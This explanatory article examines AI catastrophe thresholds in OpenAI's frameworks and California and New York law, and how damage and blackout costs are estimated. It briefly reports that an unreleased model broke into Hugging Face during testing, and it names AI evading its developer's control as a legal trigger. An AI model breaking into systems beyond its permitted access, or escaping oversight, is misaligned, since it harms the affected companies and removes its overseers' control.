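# How credible are estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from AI?

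## Where the figure of hundreds of billions comes from

Estimates of catastrophic damage from artificial intelligence (AI) put a number, usually in deaths or dollars, on the harm that advanced AI systems could do or help people do. Many of these events have never happened, such as a crippling attack on a power grid planned with a model's help, the release of an engineered pathogen, or an AI system escaping its developer's control. AI companies write such numbers into their safety policies and legislators write them into statutes, while economists, insurers and forecasters produce others by different methods. Some of these numbers are calculated, while others are thresholds that somebody chose.

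The figure of "hundreds of billions of dollars" is a chosen threshold. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has used the phrase since December 2023 to define the dangers its main safety policy covers.

### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, set out how the company would test its models for dangerous abilities and when it would hold a model back. A footnote defined catastrophic risk, the framework's subject, as any risk that could result in "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or in severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". The definition included existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity, as the most extreme case. OpenAI did not specify how many people count as "many".

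The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, made "severe harm" the key term and defined it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This added a rough number of people to the definition and left the dollar figure unchanged.

In the same footnote, OpenAI said it set "a high bar" so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work cover lesser harms. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, said in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), "The purpose of the framework is to focus on catastrophic risks." These statements explain why OpenAI set a high bar, but not why it chose hundreds of billions of dollars rather than $50 billion or $1 trillion, which would also be high. The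 footnote contains no calculation or historical comparison that would explain the choice.

The figure does its work early in the process and then drops out of sight. OpenAI uses it to decide which abilities of its models to watch most closely. An ability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the ability;
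- at least one plausible scenario reaches the level of severe harm;
- the harm is "net new", so that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible could remedy it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement pass in the 2025 version. OpenAI then sets capability thresholds for each, based on what a model can do rather than how much harm it would cause. For instance, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at that level. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them in place during development.

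From that point on, staff test what the model can do, and nobody needs to work out what an attack would cost. OpenAI says that automation at the High cyber level could increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders, but it doesn't put a dollar figure on the risk. For a model that could help create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, OpenAI describes the risk as "millions of deaths", about a thousand times the minimum in its definition of severe harm. The scenarios above that minimum differ enormously in size.

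A million small frauds could add up to hundreds of billions of dollars over some years, but the harm would build slowly, and banks and police could act against it along the way. On a plain reading, the last of the five criteria in OpenAI's framework would also rule out such fraud as a reason to track an ability, however large the total.

### The state laws

American state laws set a far lower threshold. California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or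 causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

Size alone does not meet this definition. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
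- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, and neither does harm to which the model did not materially contribute. One odd result of these conditions is that a criminal gang could apparently do $5 billion of damage in a cyberattack with a model's help without meeting California's definition, because humans directed every step.

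*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, put the original threshold in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at 100 or more deaths, compared with California's 50, or $1 billion in damages. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that finalized the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the amendment brings the act closer to California's and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The definition quoted in the alert now matches California's figures: more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

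California had also lowered its casualty threshold. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 puts it at more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis puts it at 50. Both states halved the number of people but kept the $1 billion figure, which doubled the implied ratio from $10 million to $20 million per casualty. If legislators had derived both figures from one estimate of harm, one would expect them to move together. New York's change, at least, has a simpler explanation, which is that the law is easier to comply with when both states use the same definition.

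OpenAI now uses both scales. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026 to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. That framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage or losses. California also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's paraphrase leaves out. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI explains the mismatch by saying that the older document reflects its own evolving practices and may therefore use different definitions of catastrophic risk.

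| Document | Date | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | "many individuals" severely harmed or killed | hundreds of billions of dollars, economic damage |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars, economic damage |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion, property |
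| New York, RAISE Act before amendment | December 2025 | 100 or more killed | $1 billion, damages |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | March 2026, in effect January 2027 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion, property |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | more than 50 killed | $1 billion, property damage or losses |

The same company has two very different definitions of catastrophe. Their dollar figures differ by a factor of at least 200, if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, and their numbers of people (thousands and 50) differ by a factor of at least 40. The dollar figures also cover different things, because economic damage includes more than property damage.

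OpenAI's figure may change soon. In August 2026 the company said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, looked likely to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1 OpenAI was still applying the existing framework. California will review its law every year from January 2027, but the review concerns which models and developers the law covers. It does not have to revisit the definition of catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stand unless the legislature decides on its own to reconsider them.

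### Thresholds, severity estimates and forecasts

All the figures in the table are damage thresholds, meaning levels of harm, in deaths or dollars, that a company or legislature has chosen as the trigger for a duty or precaution. A reader who sees "hundreds of billions of dollars" in a headline may easily mistake it for something else. The following three sentences sound alike, and the numbers in the second and third are invented.

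- *Damage threshold:* "We take special precautions with any ability that could lead to $200 billion in damage."
- *Severity estimate:* "A cyberattack that cut off power to a large region for weeks would cost $200 billion."
- *Forecast:* "There is a 0.5% chance in any given year of an attack that costs $200 billion."

The choice of a threshold depends on priorities. A low threshold covers more events and creates more paperwork, while a high one concentrates effort on the worst cases. New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50 in March 2026, but the change did not in itself make anyone safer or less safe. A threshold is open to criticism if it leads to bad decisions, for example by leaving out harms that deserve the same precautions.

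The severity estimate is a claim about engineering and economics. To support it, an analyst needs to know how long the power would stay off, how much each day without it would cost, and how much of the lost output businesses would make up later. The estimate could be accurate even if no attacker were able or willing to cause the blackout.

The forecast needs different evidence, including how often people have tried such attacks, how often they succeeded, and how quickly attackers and defenders are improving. A long record of attempts shows that attackers are active, but it is little help in estimating the cost of an attack far larger than any in the record. A precise estimate of what a blackout would cost is also not evidence that one is likely.

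OpenAI's thresholds do rest on a modest factual claim, since the company would not track cyberattacks unless it believed that some plausible chain of events could end in severe harm. But "plausible" has no probability attached, and is compatible with an annual chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. California's "foreseeable and material" also implies some likelihood without giving a number.

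In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The finding was about the model's ability, but it could be misread as a forecast of losses because OpenAI's framework concerns harms of hundreds of billions of dollars. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding does not establish whether anyone will use it that way, against which targets, or how much damage it would cause, and the safeguards are meant to reduce both the likelihood of such use and the damage.

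OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that declaring a threshold crossed is a poor guide to the odds of disaster. OpenAI also writes there that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its published risk tiers describe what a model can do and give no dollar sums or yearly probabilities.

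### Severity, frequency and expected loss

Insurers and risk analysts use three standard terms to describe the size and likelihood of losses. Severity is how much an event costs if it happens. Frequency is how often such events happen, usually per year. Expected loss is the average loss per year. They calculate it by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results.

Take the invented attack again, with a severity of $200 billion and a 0.5% chance each year:

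$200 billion × 0.005 = $1 billion a year

The return period is the average time between losses of at least a given size. For a loss with a 0.5% chance each year, it is 1 ÷ 0.005, or 200 years. Such a loss can happen in any year, including the year after a previous one. If the annual chance stays the same, the probability of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, over ten years and 14% over 30 years. Over the full 200 years it is only 63%, which leaves a better than one in three chance of no such loss in that time.

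Very different risks can have the same expected loss:

| Cost if it happens | Chance each year | Return period | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 1 year | $1 billion | 100% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 10 years | $1 billion | 65% |
| $200 billion | 0.5% | 200 years | $1 billion | 5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1,000 years | $1 billion | 1% |

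A government could treat the loss in the top row as a running cost. The loss in the bottom row would most likely not occur in the lifetime of anyone now in office, but it might be ruinous if it did. Reporting only "an expected loss of $1 billion a year" hides this difference, while "$200 billion" on its own omits the 0.5% annual probability.

When losses of several sizes are possible, each size has its own return period. Suppose that, besides the $200 billion attack, there is a separate 5% chance each year of one that costs $2 billion. The expected loss rises from $1 billion to $1.1 billion a year. The return period for a loss of at least $2 billion is now about 18 years, while for a loss of at least $200 billion it is still 200 years. Any loss that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so losses that meet the lower threshold must be at least as frequent. A forecast of an "AI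 catastrophe" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the term is defined. In this example, someone using a $1 billion threshold would put the chance at more than 5% a year, and someone using OpenAI's threshold would put it at 0.5%, even if they agreed on the size and likelihood of each attack.

An error in either the cost or the probability also produces a proportional error in the expected loss. Suppose analysts knew the attack would cost $200 billion, but experts' estimates of its yearly probability ranged from 0.05% to 5%. The expected loss would then range from $100 million to $10 billion a year, and further work on the cost estimate would not narrow that range.

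## Deciding what counts as damage

Even when nobody disputes what an attack did, estimates of its cost can differ by a factor of forty, because analysts count different things. Take an invented case. Criminals use an AI system to sabotage several large chemical plants in one country, with these results:

- 2,000 people die;
- the owners of the plants and nearby buildings lose property that will cost $30 billion to replace, and insurers pay $12 billion of that;
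- firms that depend on the plants lose $60 billion of output, then make up $40 billion of it over the next two years;
- share prices fall by $400 billion in the week after the attack.

### Property, output and insurance

The $30 billion is a direct loss, which the victims themselves suffer, and the $60 billion is an indirect loss, which falls on others as a result. *The Economics of Natural Disasters* (Hallegatte and Przyluski, 2010), a World Bank working paper, argues that direct loss alone is a poor guide to how serious a disaster is. One of its examples is the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, which closed for a month after a 1989 earthquake. The price of replacing a bridge need not match the business a city loses without it. For a minor road with a good alternative route, the repair could cost more than the closure.

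Analysts also define direct and indirect loss differently. Some count a victim's own lost production as direct and others count it as indirect, so two "direct loss" figures may not be comparable.

Insured loss is the part that insurers pay, here $12 billion. It is often the first firm number after a disaster because insurers keep records of claims, but it leaves out uninsured property, most long-term disruption and the deaths. A figure labeled "cost" can have similar omissions. According to the National Research Council's *The Impacts of Natural Disasters* (1999), a study of how the United States should measure such losses, "costs" usually means only the cash that insurers and governments pay out, while "losses" covers the wider damage.

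Lost output is harder to measure, partly because some of it comes back. A paint maker that runs out of solvent in March may run extra shifts in June. In the invented attack, firms make up some of their lost output this way, but $20 billion of it is never produced. The National Research Council suggested that, over a whole economy and a long enough period, a disaster's gains and losses might cancel out, though they would fall on different people. Economic models can miss much of this recovery because they are based on how firms behave in normal times. One review the council cited found that simulations of Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, overestimated its effects by perhaps 70 to 85 percent.

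An estimate can add property damage and lost output together, within limits. In theory, a plant is worth the output it will produce over its lifetime, discounted to today, so adding the value of a destroyed plant to everything it would have produced counts the same loss twice. Hallegatte and Przyluski add only the output lost until rebuilding is finished. The country has to spend $30 billion of labor and materials on rebuilding, which it can't use for anything else, and it goes without the output in the meantime. Similarly, a family whose house is rebuilt in a day loses only the cost of rebuilding, but if the work takes a year, the family also loses a year of housing.

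Lost sales can also be counted twice. Suppose a plant fails to deliver $1 million of solvent, and a paint maker loses $3 million of sales as a result. The total loss is $3 million, not $4 million, because the price of the paint already includes the solvent.

### Share prices, stolen money and spending on defense

In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Emma Surnow expects AI-powered cyberattacks to cause stock market shocks. She finds that small attacks cause brief dips in a company's share price, while major ones can cause larger and longer falls.

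But a share price is investors' estimate of future profits, so part of the $400 billion fall reflects the same wrecked plants and missed sales as the other figures. Even if listed companies bore all $90 billion of the property and output losses, $310 billion of the fall would remain. That remainder might reflect fear of further attacks, higher security costs or panic. Fear of further attacks is a forecast of other events, and panic could reverse within weeks. A fall that persists may mean that early estimates of the damage were too low, but adding it to them would still be a mistake. Some companies also gain. Surnow notes that shares in several security firms rose in the months after the AI company Anthropic announced a project built around Mythos, its model for finding software flaws.

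Stolen money raises a different problem, because standard cost-benefit analysis treats money that moves from one person to another as a transfer, not a loss of wealth. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange lost the money, but by that standard no wealth disappeared. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for judging public spending, says this reasoning would make fraud against the state look almost harmless. It tells officials to count the stolen money as a loss, ideally by treating the fraudster as outside British society.

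The estimated damage from a data breach at the credit agency Equifax depends heavily on which costs are counted. By Surnow's figures, the breach led to $221.5 million in short-term costs, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The total is at least $1.8 billion, eight times the short-term costs. The settlements are transfers, though they may also reflect harm to customers that isn't counted elsewhere. The security improvements are spending on defense and will presumably prevent some future losses.

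Estimates for whole countries raise the same question. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the AI policy research organization GovAI, puts the damage at roughly $500 billion a year, including $100 billion in additional spending on defense. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations and harm to national security because they are harder to measure.

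### Whose losses, over what period, and net of what

Suppose foreign competitors, rather than the affected firms, make up the $40 billion of output. The country has lost $60 billion of output, but the world has lost only $20 billion. Costs can also spread abroad. Hurricane Katrina raised world oil prices in 2005, and a count limited to the United States would capture only part of that cost. The Green Book counts effects on UK residents, which is sensible when deciding how to spend British taxes but poorly suited to estimating the damage from an attack on software used worldwide.

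GovAI's figure also differs from the invented attack because it is a yearly total of a vast number of separate crimes, none of which need be catastrophic. GovAI points out that a rise of about 20% would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach damage thresholds that some AI companies use, although company frameworks typically concern single large events. A total means little without the period it covers, because any steady loss will pass any threshold over enough years.

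Defenders also use AI. Surnow cites an Anthropic report that large technology companies using Mythos found more than 10,000 software flaws within a month of its release. If fixing flaws like these prevented $50 billion of losses in the year of the chemical plant attack, AI's net harm that year would be $50 billion lower than its gross harm. GovAI thinks AI could reduce cybercrime on balance.

Net harm is the better measure of whether the world is safer with a model than without it. Gross harm is more useful for deciding which attacks to guard against, because stopping one attack doesn't help the victims of another. The thresholds in state law and in OpenAI's framework concern gross harm, so an incident that passes them counts even if the same model has prevented several others.

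### The value of a statistical life

To include the 2,000 deaths in a dollar total, an analyst needs to put a price on them. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which is based on the value of small reductions in many people's risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so on average one of them will die. If each would pay $142 to remove the risk, the group would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death. That total is the value of a statistical life, not the amount any one person would accept in exchange for dying. UK government research on the British equivalent, the value of a prevented fatality, also adds up what people would pay to reduce their risk.

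Economists find out what people would pay by watching their choices or by asking them. If workers want an extra $1,420 a year to take a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their annual risk of death, the result is again $14.2 million. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies of this kind. Surveys can cover risks that wages don't reflect, but the Green Book warns that people's answers are often biased or inconsistent.

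The $14.2 million figure comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated in March 2026) and applies to analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has since risen with prices and incomes.

The British value is much lower. The Green Book refers officials to a transport data book for the current number. In a letter to a transport magazine, *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, Francis (2018) put the value of preventing a fatal accident at about £2 million, so today's should be somewhat higher after inflation. The London Economic reported on an academic study that called the method behind an earlier value of about £1.8 million invalid and proposed £8.59 million instead.

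Australia's figure, from the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026), is also well below the American one. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a global average from national incomes. It uses international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

| Source of the value | Value per death | 2,000 deaths |
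|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation, 2025 | $14.2 million | $28.4 billion |
| Office of Impact Analysis, Australia, 2025 | A$5.87 million | A$11.7 billion |
| Pega and colleagues, global average, 2024 | 3.76 million international dollars | 7.5 billion international dollars |
| UK transport value, as given by Francis, 2018 | about £2 million | about £4 billion |

Some analysts count years of life instead of lives. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), the UK health department values a year of life in full health at £70,000. If the 2,000 victims each lost 40 such years, the total before discounting would be £5.6 billion. If they were elderly and lost five years each, it would be £700 million.

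### Changes in American practice

Two US agencies changed how they value deaths in early 2026. One was the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in January stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the agency considered its past valuations too uncertain. Newsday reported that Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method, called using a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented".

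The legal effect is smaller than that suggests. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that Congress never told the EPA to set most air standards by weighing costs against the dollar value of health. The agency still estimates how many tons of pollution a rule will prevent. But an effect with no dollar value assigned to it adds nothing to a dollar total, just as if it were worth zero. The Green Book gives this as the reason for putting a monetary value on safety.

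In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped its 2024 guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, and went back to one value for all ages, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2026). The commission's notice (Federal Register, 2026) cited Viscusi's earlier objection that the doubling had "no sound rationale". The Department of Transportation raised the value it places on a life in March, as usual, so US agencies now differ more than they did in 2025.

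### Why the method strains at mass death

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and multiplying it by a large number of deaths assumes that people would pay proportionally more to remove large ones. If someone would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would have to pay $7.1 million to remove a one-in-two risk, and few people have that much. Many people would also refuse any sum of money to face a risk that large. The method's figure for large risks could therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on whether damage means what people would pay to avoid the risk or what they would accept to face it.

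Two thousand deaths is not obviously too many to price one by one. Spread over about 340 million Americans, the risk is 1 in 170,000 per person, well within the range that transport officials deal with. But if all the victims live in a town of 20,000 beside one of the plants, the risk there is 1 in 10. The town may also lose its doctors, its employers and whole families at once, and pricing each death separately leaves out those losses. The Green Book says its values are not meant for emergencies or rescues.

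Because the values rise with income, using national figures also counts a death in a poor country as a smaller loss than one in a rich country. Pega and colleagues therefore call for a separate analysis of who gains and who loses. A single global value avoids this problem but would value American deaths at about a quarter of the figure American agencies use.

### Adding up the invented attack

The 2,000 deaths come to $26 billion at $13 million a life, which is close to the value used in US transport policy for 2023. The totals below all describe the same attack.

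| What the analyst counts | Sum, in billions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | 12 | $12 billion |
| All property | 30 | $30 billion |
| Property and output never made up | 30 + 20 | $50 billion |
| Property, output never made up, and deaths | 30 + 20 + 26 | $76 billion |
| Property, all lost output, and deaths | 30 + 60 + 26 | $116 billion |
| Fall in share prices | 400 | $400 billion |
| Property, all lost output, deaths and share prices | 30 + 60 + 26 + 400 | $516 billion |

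$76 billion is the most defensible total for the loss to society as a whole. It is slightly too low because it leaves out the overtime that firms pay to catch up on production. The $116 billion total includes output that firms later produced, so it measures the disruption at its worst rather than the lasting loss. The $516 billion total also counts property and output a second time through share prices.

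Adding the insurance payout would bring the total to $528 billion, but this would be another double count because the payout only moves part of the $30 billion loss from the owners to their insurers. Adding the wages the dead would have earned would also be a mistake, because what people will pay to stay alive already reflects the income they expect to live on.

### What the thresholds imply about a death

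OpenAI's framework does not define "economic damage". The attack meets the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars if the damage is counted as $516 billion, but not if it is counted as $76 billion. It would probably qualify either way because of the number of deaths.

Dividing the dollar figure in a threshold by the number of people gives an implied price per death. In California and New York it is $20 million, about 1.4 times the US transport value. OpenAI's threshold is less precise, with "hundreds of billions" of dollars and "thousands" of people. Using $200 billion and 2,000 people gives $100 million, seven times the transport value, but the ratio could be anywhere from $22 million ($200 billion and 9,000 people) to $450 million ($900 billion and 2,000 people).

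The state ratio is also imprecise. Both states count serious injuries along with deaths, and agencies price most injuries at a fraction of a death, so $20 million per person is more generous than it looks. The states' $1 billion threshold also covers only property damage. If lost output were twice the property damage, as in the invented attack before firms catch up, an event at the threshold would cost $3 billion in all, or $60 million per person.

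The word "or" in these definitions creates two separate triggers, and whoever set them may have had different attacks in mind for each, such as a pathogen that kills thousands of people without damaging a building and malware that wipes computers, costing billions but killing nobody. The thresholds therefore don't show that legislators value a life at $20 million or that OpenAI values one at $100 million. California's definition excludes an attack that kills 30 people and destroys $600 million of property, because it reaches only 60% of each threshold. If 50 deaths and $1 billion were equivalent, the two percentages would be added together and the attack would qualify.

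OpenAI's definition has the same gap on a larger scale. An attack that killed 2,000 people and damaged nothing would meet it, while one that killed 500 and did $150 billion of damage apparently would not. If each life is valued at $13 million, the total harm is $26 billion in the first attack and $156.5 billion in the second.

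## Estimating the cost of one large attack on a power grid

To estimate the cost of a blackout, an analyst starts with three numbers: how many people lose power, for how many days, and what each day costs per person. The analyst then adds the cost of deaths and any losses that spread to other regions or outlast the blackout. Two research groups have estimated the cost of a cyberattack that cuts power to more than 90 million Americans. One group's total is more than twice the other's, even though it assumes about half as much time without power.

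### A hundred million people for a week

GovAI started from the total and worked back to the event. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, its researchers estimate that $100 billion of damage would take a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week. Dividing the damage by the people and the days gives the implied daily cost:

$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) = about $143 per person per day

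The US economy produces roughly $90,000 per person a year, or nearly $250 a day. GovAI's total is therefore equivalent to losing a little under 60% of normal output during the blackout. That is a reasonable figure, since firms with generators keep working and others catch up later, but spoiled food and damaged equipment add to the cost. At the same daily cost, the blackout would have to last two weeks to reach $200 billion, the minimum for OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

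Analysts usually estimate the daily cost separately for homes and businesses. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, uses a calculator that values an outage at what a household would pay to avoid it and at what a firm would lose from it. Firms bear nearly all of the cost. Routine power cuts cost the United States about $96 billion a year, according to one 2004 estimate updated to 2015 prices, and two-thirds of that comes from interruptions of five minutes or less. The attack in GovAI's scenario would do about as much damage in a week as routine power cuts do in a year.

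No known cyberattack has caused a blackout close to the size of the one in GovAI's scenario. In 2015 Russian military hackers left more than 200,000 Ukrainians without power for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). If "several" means six, the attack caused about 50,000 person-days of blackout, where a person-day is one person without power for one day. GovAI's scenario has 700 million person-days, or 14,000 times as many. GovAI similarly estimates that its scenario is about 10,000 times larger than any grid cyberattack on record.

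A more recent case may have narrowed the gap. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* mentions reports that US Cyber Command switched power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, during the raid to capture Nicolás Maduro. If three million people lost power for half a day, GovAI's scenario would still be more than 450 times larger. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026.

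### How Business Blackout reached $243 billion

The other estimate is older and much more detailed. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes an attack that damages generators and cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. It estimates the cost of three variants. All three affect the same area, but the outage lasts longer in the second and third, and the third also has twice as many damaged generators.

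| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged generators | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90% of power is back | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average days without power | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Direct loss | $60.9 billion | $130.2 billion | $222.8 billion |
| Lost output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Insured loss | $21.4 billion | $40.0 billion | $71.1 billion |
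| Direct loss per person per day | $173 | $173 | $173 |
| Five-year loss per person per day | $691 | $724 | $796 |

The last two rows are the losses divided by 93 million people and the average number of days without power. We use the average because power comes back gradually. In S1, about half the area has power again within three days, so assuming that all 93 million people go without it for the full two weeks would overstate the total time without power almost fourfold.

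The estimate of direct losses depends on the dollar value assigned to each kilowatt-hour that customers do not receive. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) takes these values from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria, because nobody had published equally detailed figures for the United States. Shops and wholesalers lose $81 per undelivered kilowatt-hour in a four-hour outage but $37 in a 48-hour outage, because the first hours do the most harm. The average loss across all customers is about $6 per kilowatt-hour, some 50 times what they pay for the electricity.

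The survey stopped at 48 hours, so the researchers applied the 48-hour prices to every longer outage, which is why the direct loss is $173 per person per day in all three variants. They expected the true cost per hour to keep falling and called their choice a worst case. The direct loss does look high, because it exceeds the region's entire output, which the appendix puts at $4.97 trillion in 2013, or $146 per person per day. Growth between 2013 and 2015 explains part of the difference, and $7.5 billion of the S1 loss falls on households, whose inconvenience does not count as output. Even so, the estimate implies that almost no firms keep working during the outage.

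The headline figure of $243 billion comes from a separate calculation. For as long as the power is off, the researchers assumed that the affected region exports nothing and that its consumption and labor productivity fall by half. In S1 the region has 29.5% of the US population and loses 3.78 of the roughly 91 days in a quarter, so national consumption falls by:

29.5% × (3.78 ÷ 91) × 50% = 0.61%

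They fed these shocks into a model of the US economy, along with a fall in market confidence of 5% in S1, 10% in S2 and 20% in X1. The $243 billion is the total output lost over five years compared with an economy that wasn't attacked, although output returns to its pre-attack level before the end of the third year.

That gap equals about 18 days of the region's output, for a blackout that lasts under four days on average. Lasting harm could explain some of the gap, since firms may move away and foreign investors may go elsewhere. But neither the report nor its appendix explains how the confidence figures were calculated or gives a total without them, so readers can't tell how much of the $243 billion depends on them. Models of this kind can also fail to count much of the lost production that firms make up later.

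The estimate depends most on whether it counts direct losses or losses over five years. At the S1 five-year rate of $691 per person per day, GovAI's week-long blackout would cost $484 billion, and a blackout affecting 100 million people would pass $100 billion in a day and a half. At the direct rate of $173, it would take nearly six days to pass $100 billion. Business Blackout uses 2015 dollars, and prices have risen by more than a third since then, so both times would be shorter in today's money.

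Physical damage is small compared with the total estimated cost. In S1, insurers pay $633 million for generators, $595 million for perishable stock and $465 million for household contents, mostly food from fridges and freezers. These insured property losses total about $1.7 billion, in a disaster estimated to cost $243 billion. The attack would pass California's $1 billion property threshold only narrowly, and largely because of spoiled food.

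### What the 1-in-200 label rested on

According to the report's summary, the scenario is "within the benchmark return period of 1:200" that insurers must be able to withstand. An annex explains that the return periods are for power losses from accidents or weather, which the researchers used to size the three variants. S1, the $243 billion variant, matches a loss expected about once in 50 years, and S2 one expected about once in 100. Only X1, the trillion-dollar variant, matches a 1-in-200 loss. None of these numbers reflects how often anyone tries to attack the grid or succeeds, so the 1:200 label doesn't mean that such an attack has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. The researchers say they had no long record of attacks to work from.

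The 1-in-200 label is poorly supported even for storms. It comes from 1,102 US outages between 2002 and 2014, and 13 years is too short a period to reliably estimate the size of an event expected once in 200. Some of the data is also wrong. The appendix lists thunderstorms in July 2012 as each knocking out more than 300,000 megawatts in one grid region, but that region and its neighbor together used about 190,000 at their peak. Another row lists 103,000 megawatts lost and 480 customers affected, which makes sense only if the two figures are swapped.

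These impossible storms are among the largest events in the data, which have the most influence on estimates of rare losses. The resulting 1-in-200 loss is 431,000 megawatts, more than twice the two regions' combined peak. The mistakes don't affect the estimated cost of the blackout, which depends only on people, days and dollars, but the 1-in-200 label should not be treated as a forecast.

### What real blackouts have cost

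The costs of real blackouts are also estimates, but the number of people affected and the length of the outage are known. In August 2003 a fault cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, some for as long as four days. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States, where about 40 million of those people lived. If they went without power for a day on average, the cost was $100 to $250 per person per day, or about $130 to $320 in 2015 dollars. Business Blackout's direct loss of $173 falls within that range, while its five-year loss of $691 is more than twice the top of it.

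The blackout of April 28, 2025 cost less. It cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, but most places had it back within a day. Spain's main employers' federation estimated the cost to Spain at about €1.6 billion, roughly a third of the country's daily output.

The February 2021 freeze in Texas suggests the opposite. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the state's losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. Even if 12 million people had gone without power for a full week, which is more than actually did, the cost would be $950 to $1,550 per person per day, above the highest rate in Business Blackout. But the total includes burst pipes and other damage that the cold caused or contributed to. The appendix to Business Blackout warns of this problem, since weather causes most large outages and also does damage of its own.

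A blackout's length alone is a poor guide to its cost. According to the appendix, a two-month blackout in central Auckland in 1998 cost $56 million, while a two-minute blackout in Taiwan in 1997 cost $11 million, mostly at a single plastics factory.

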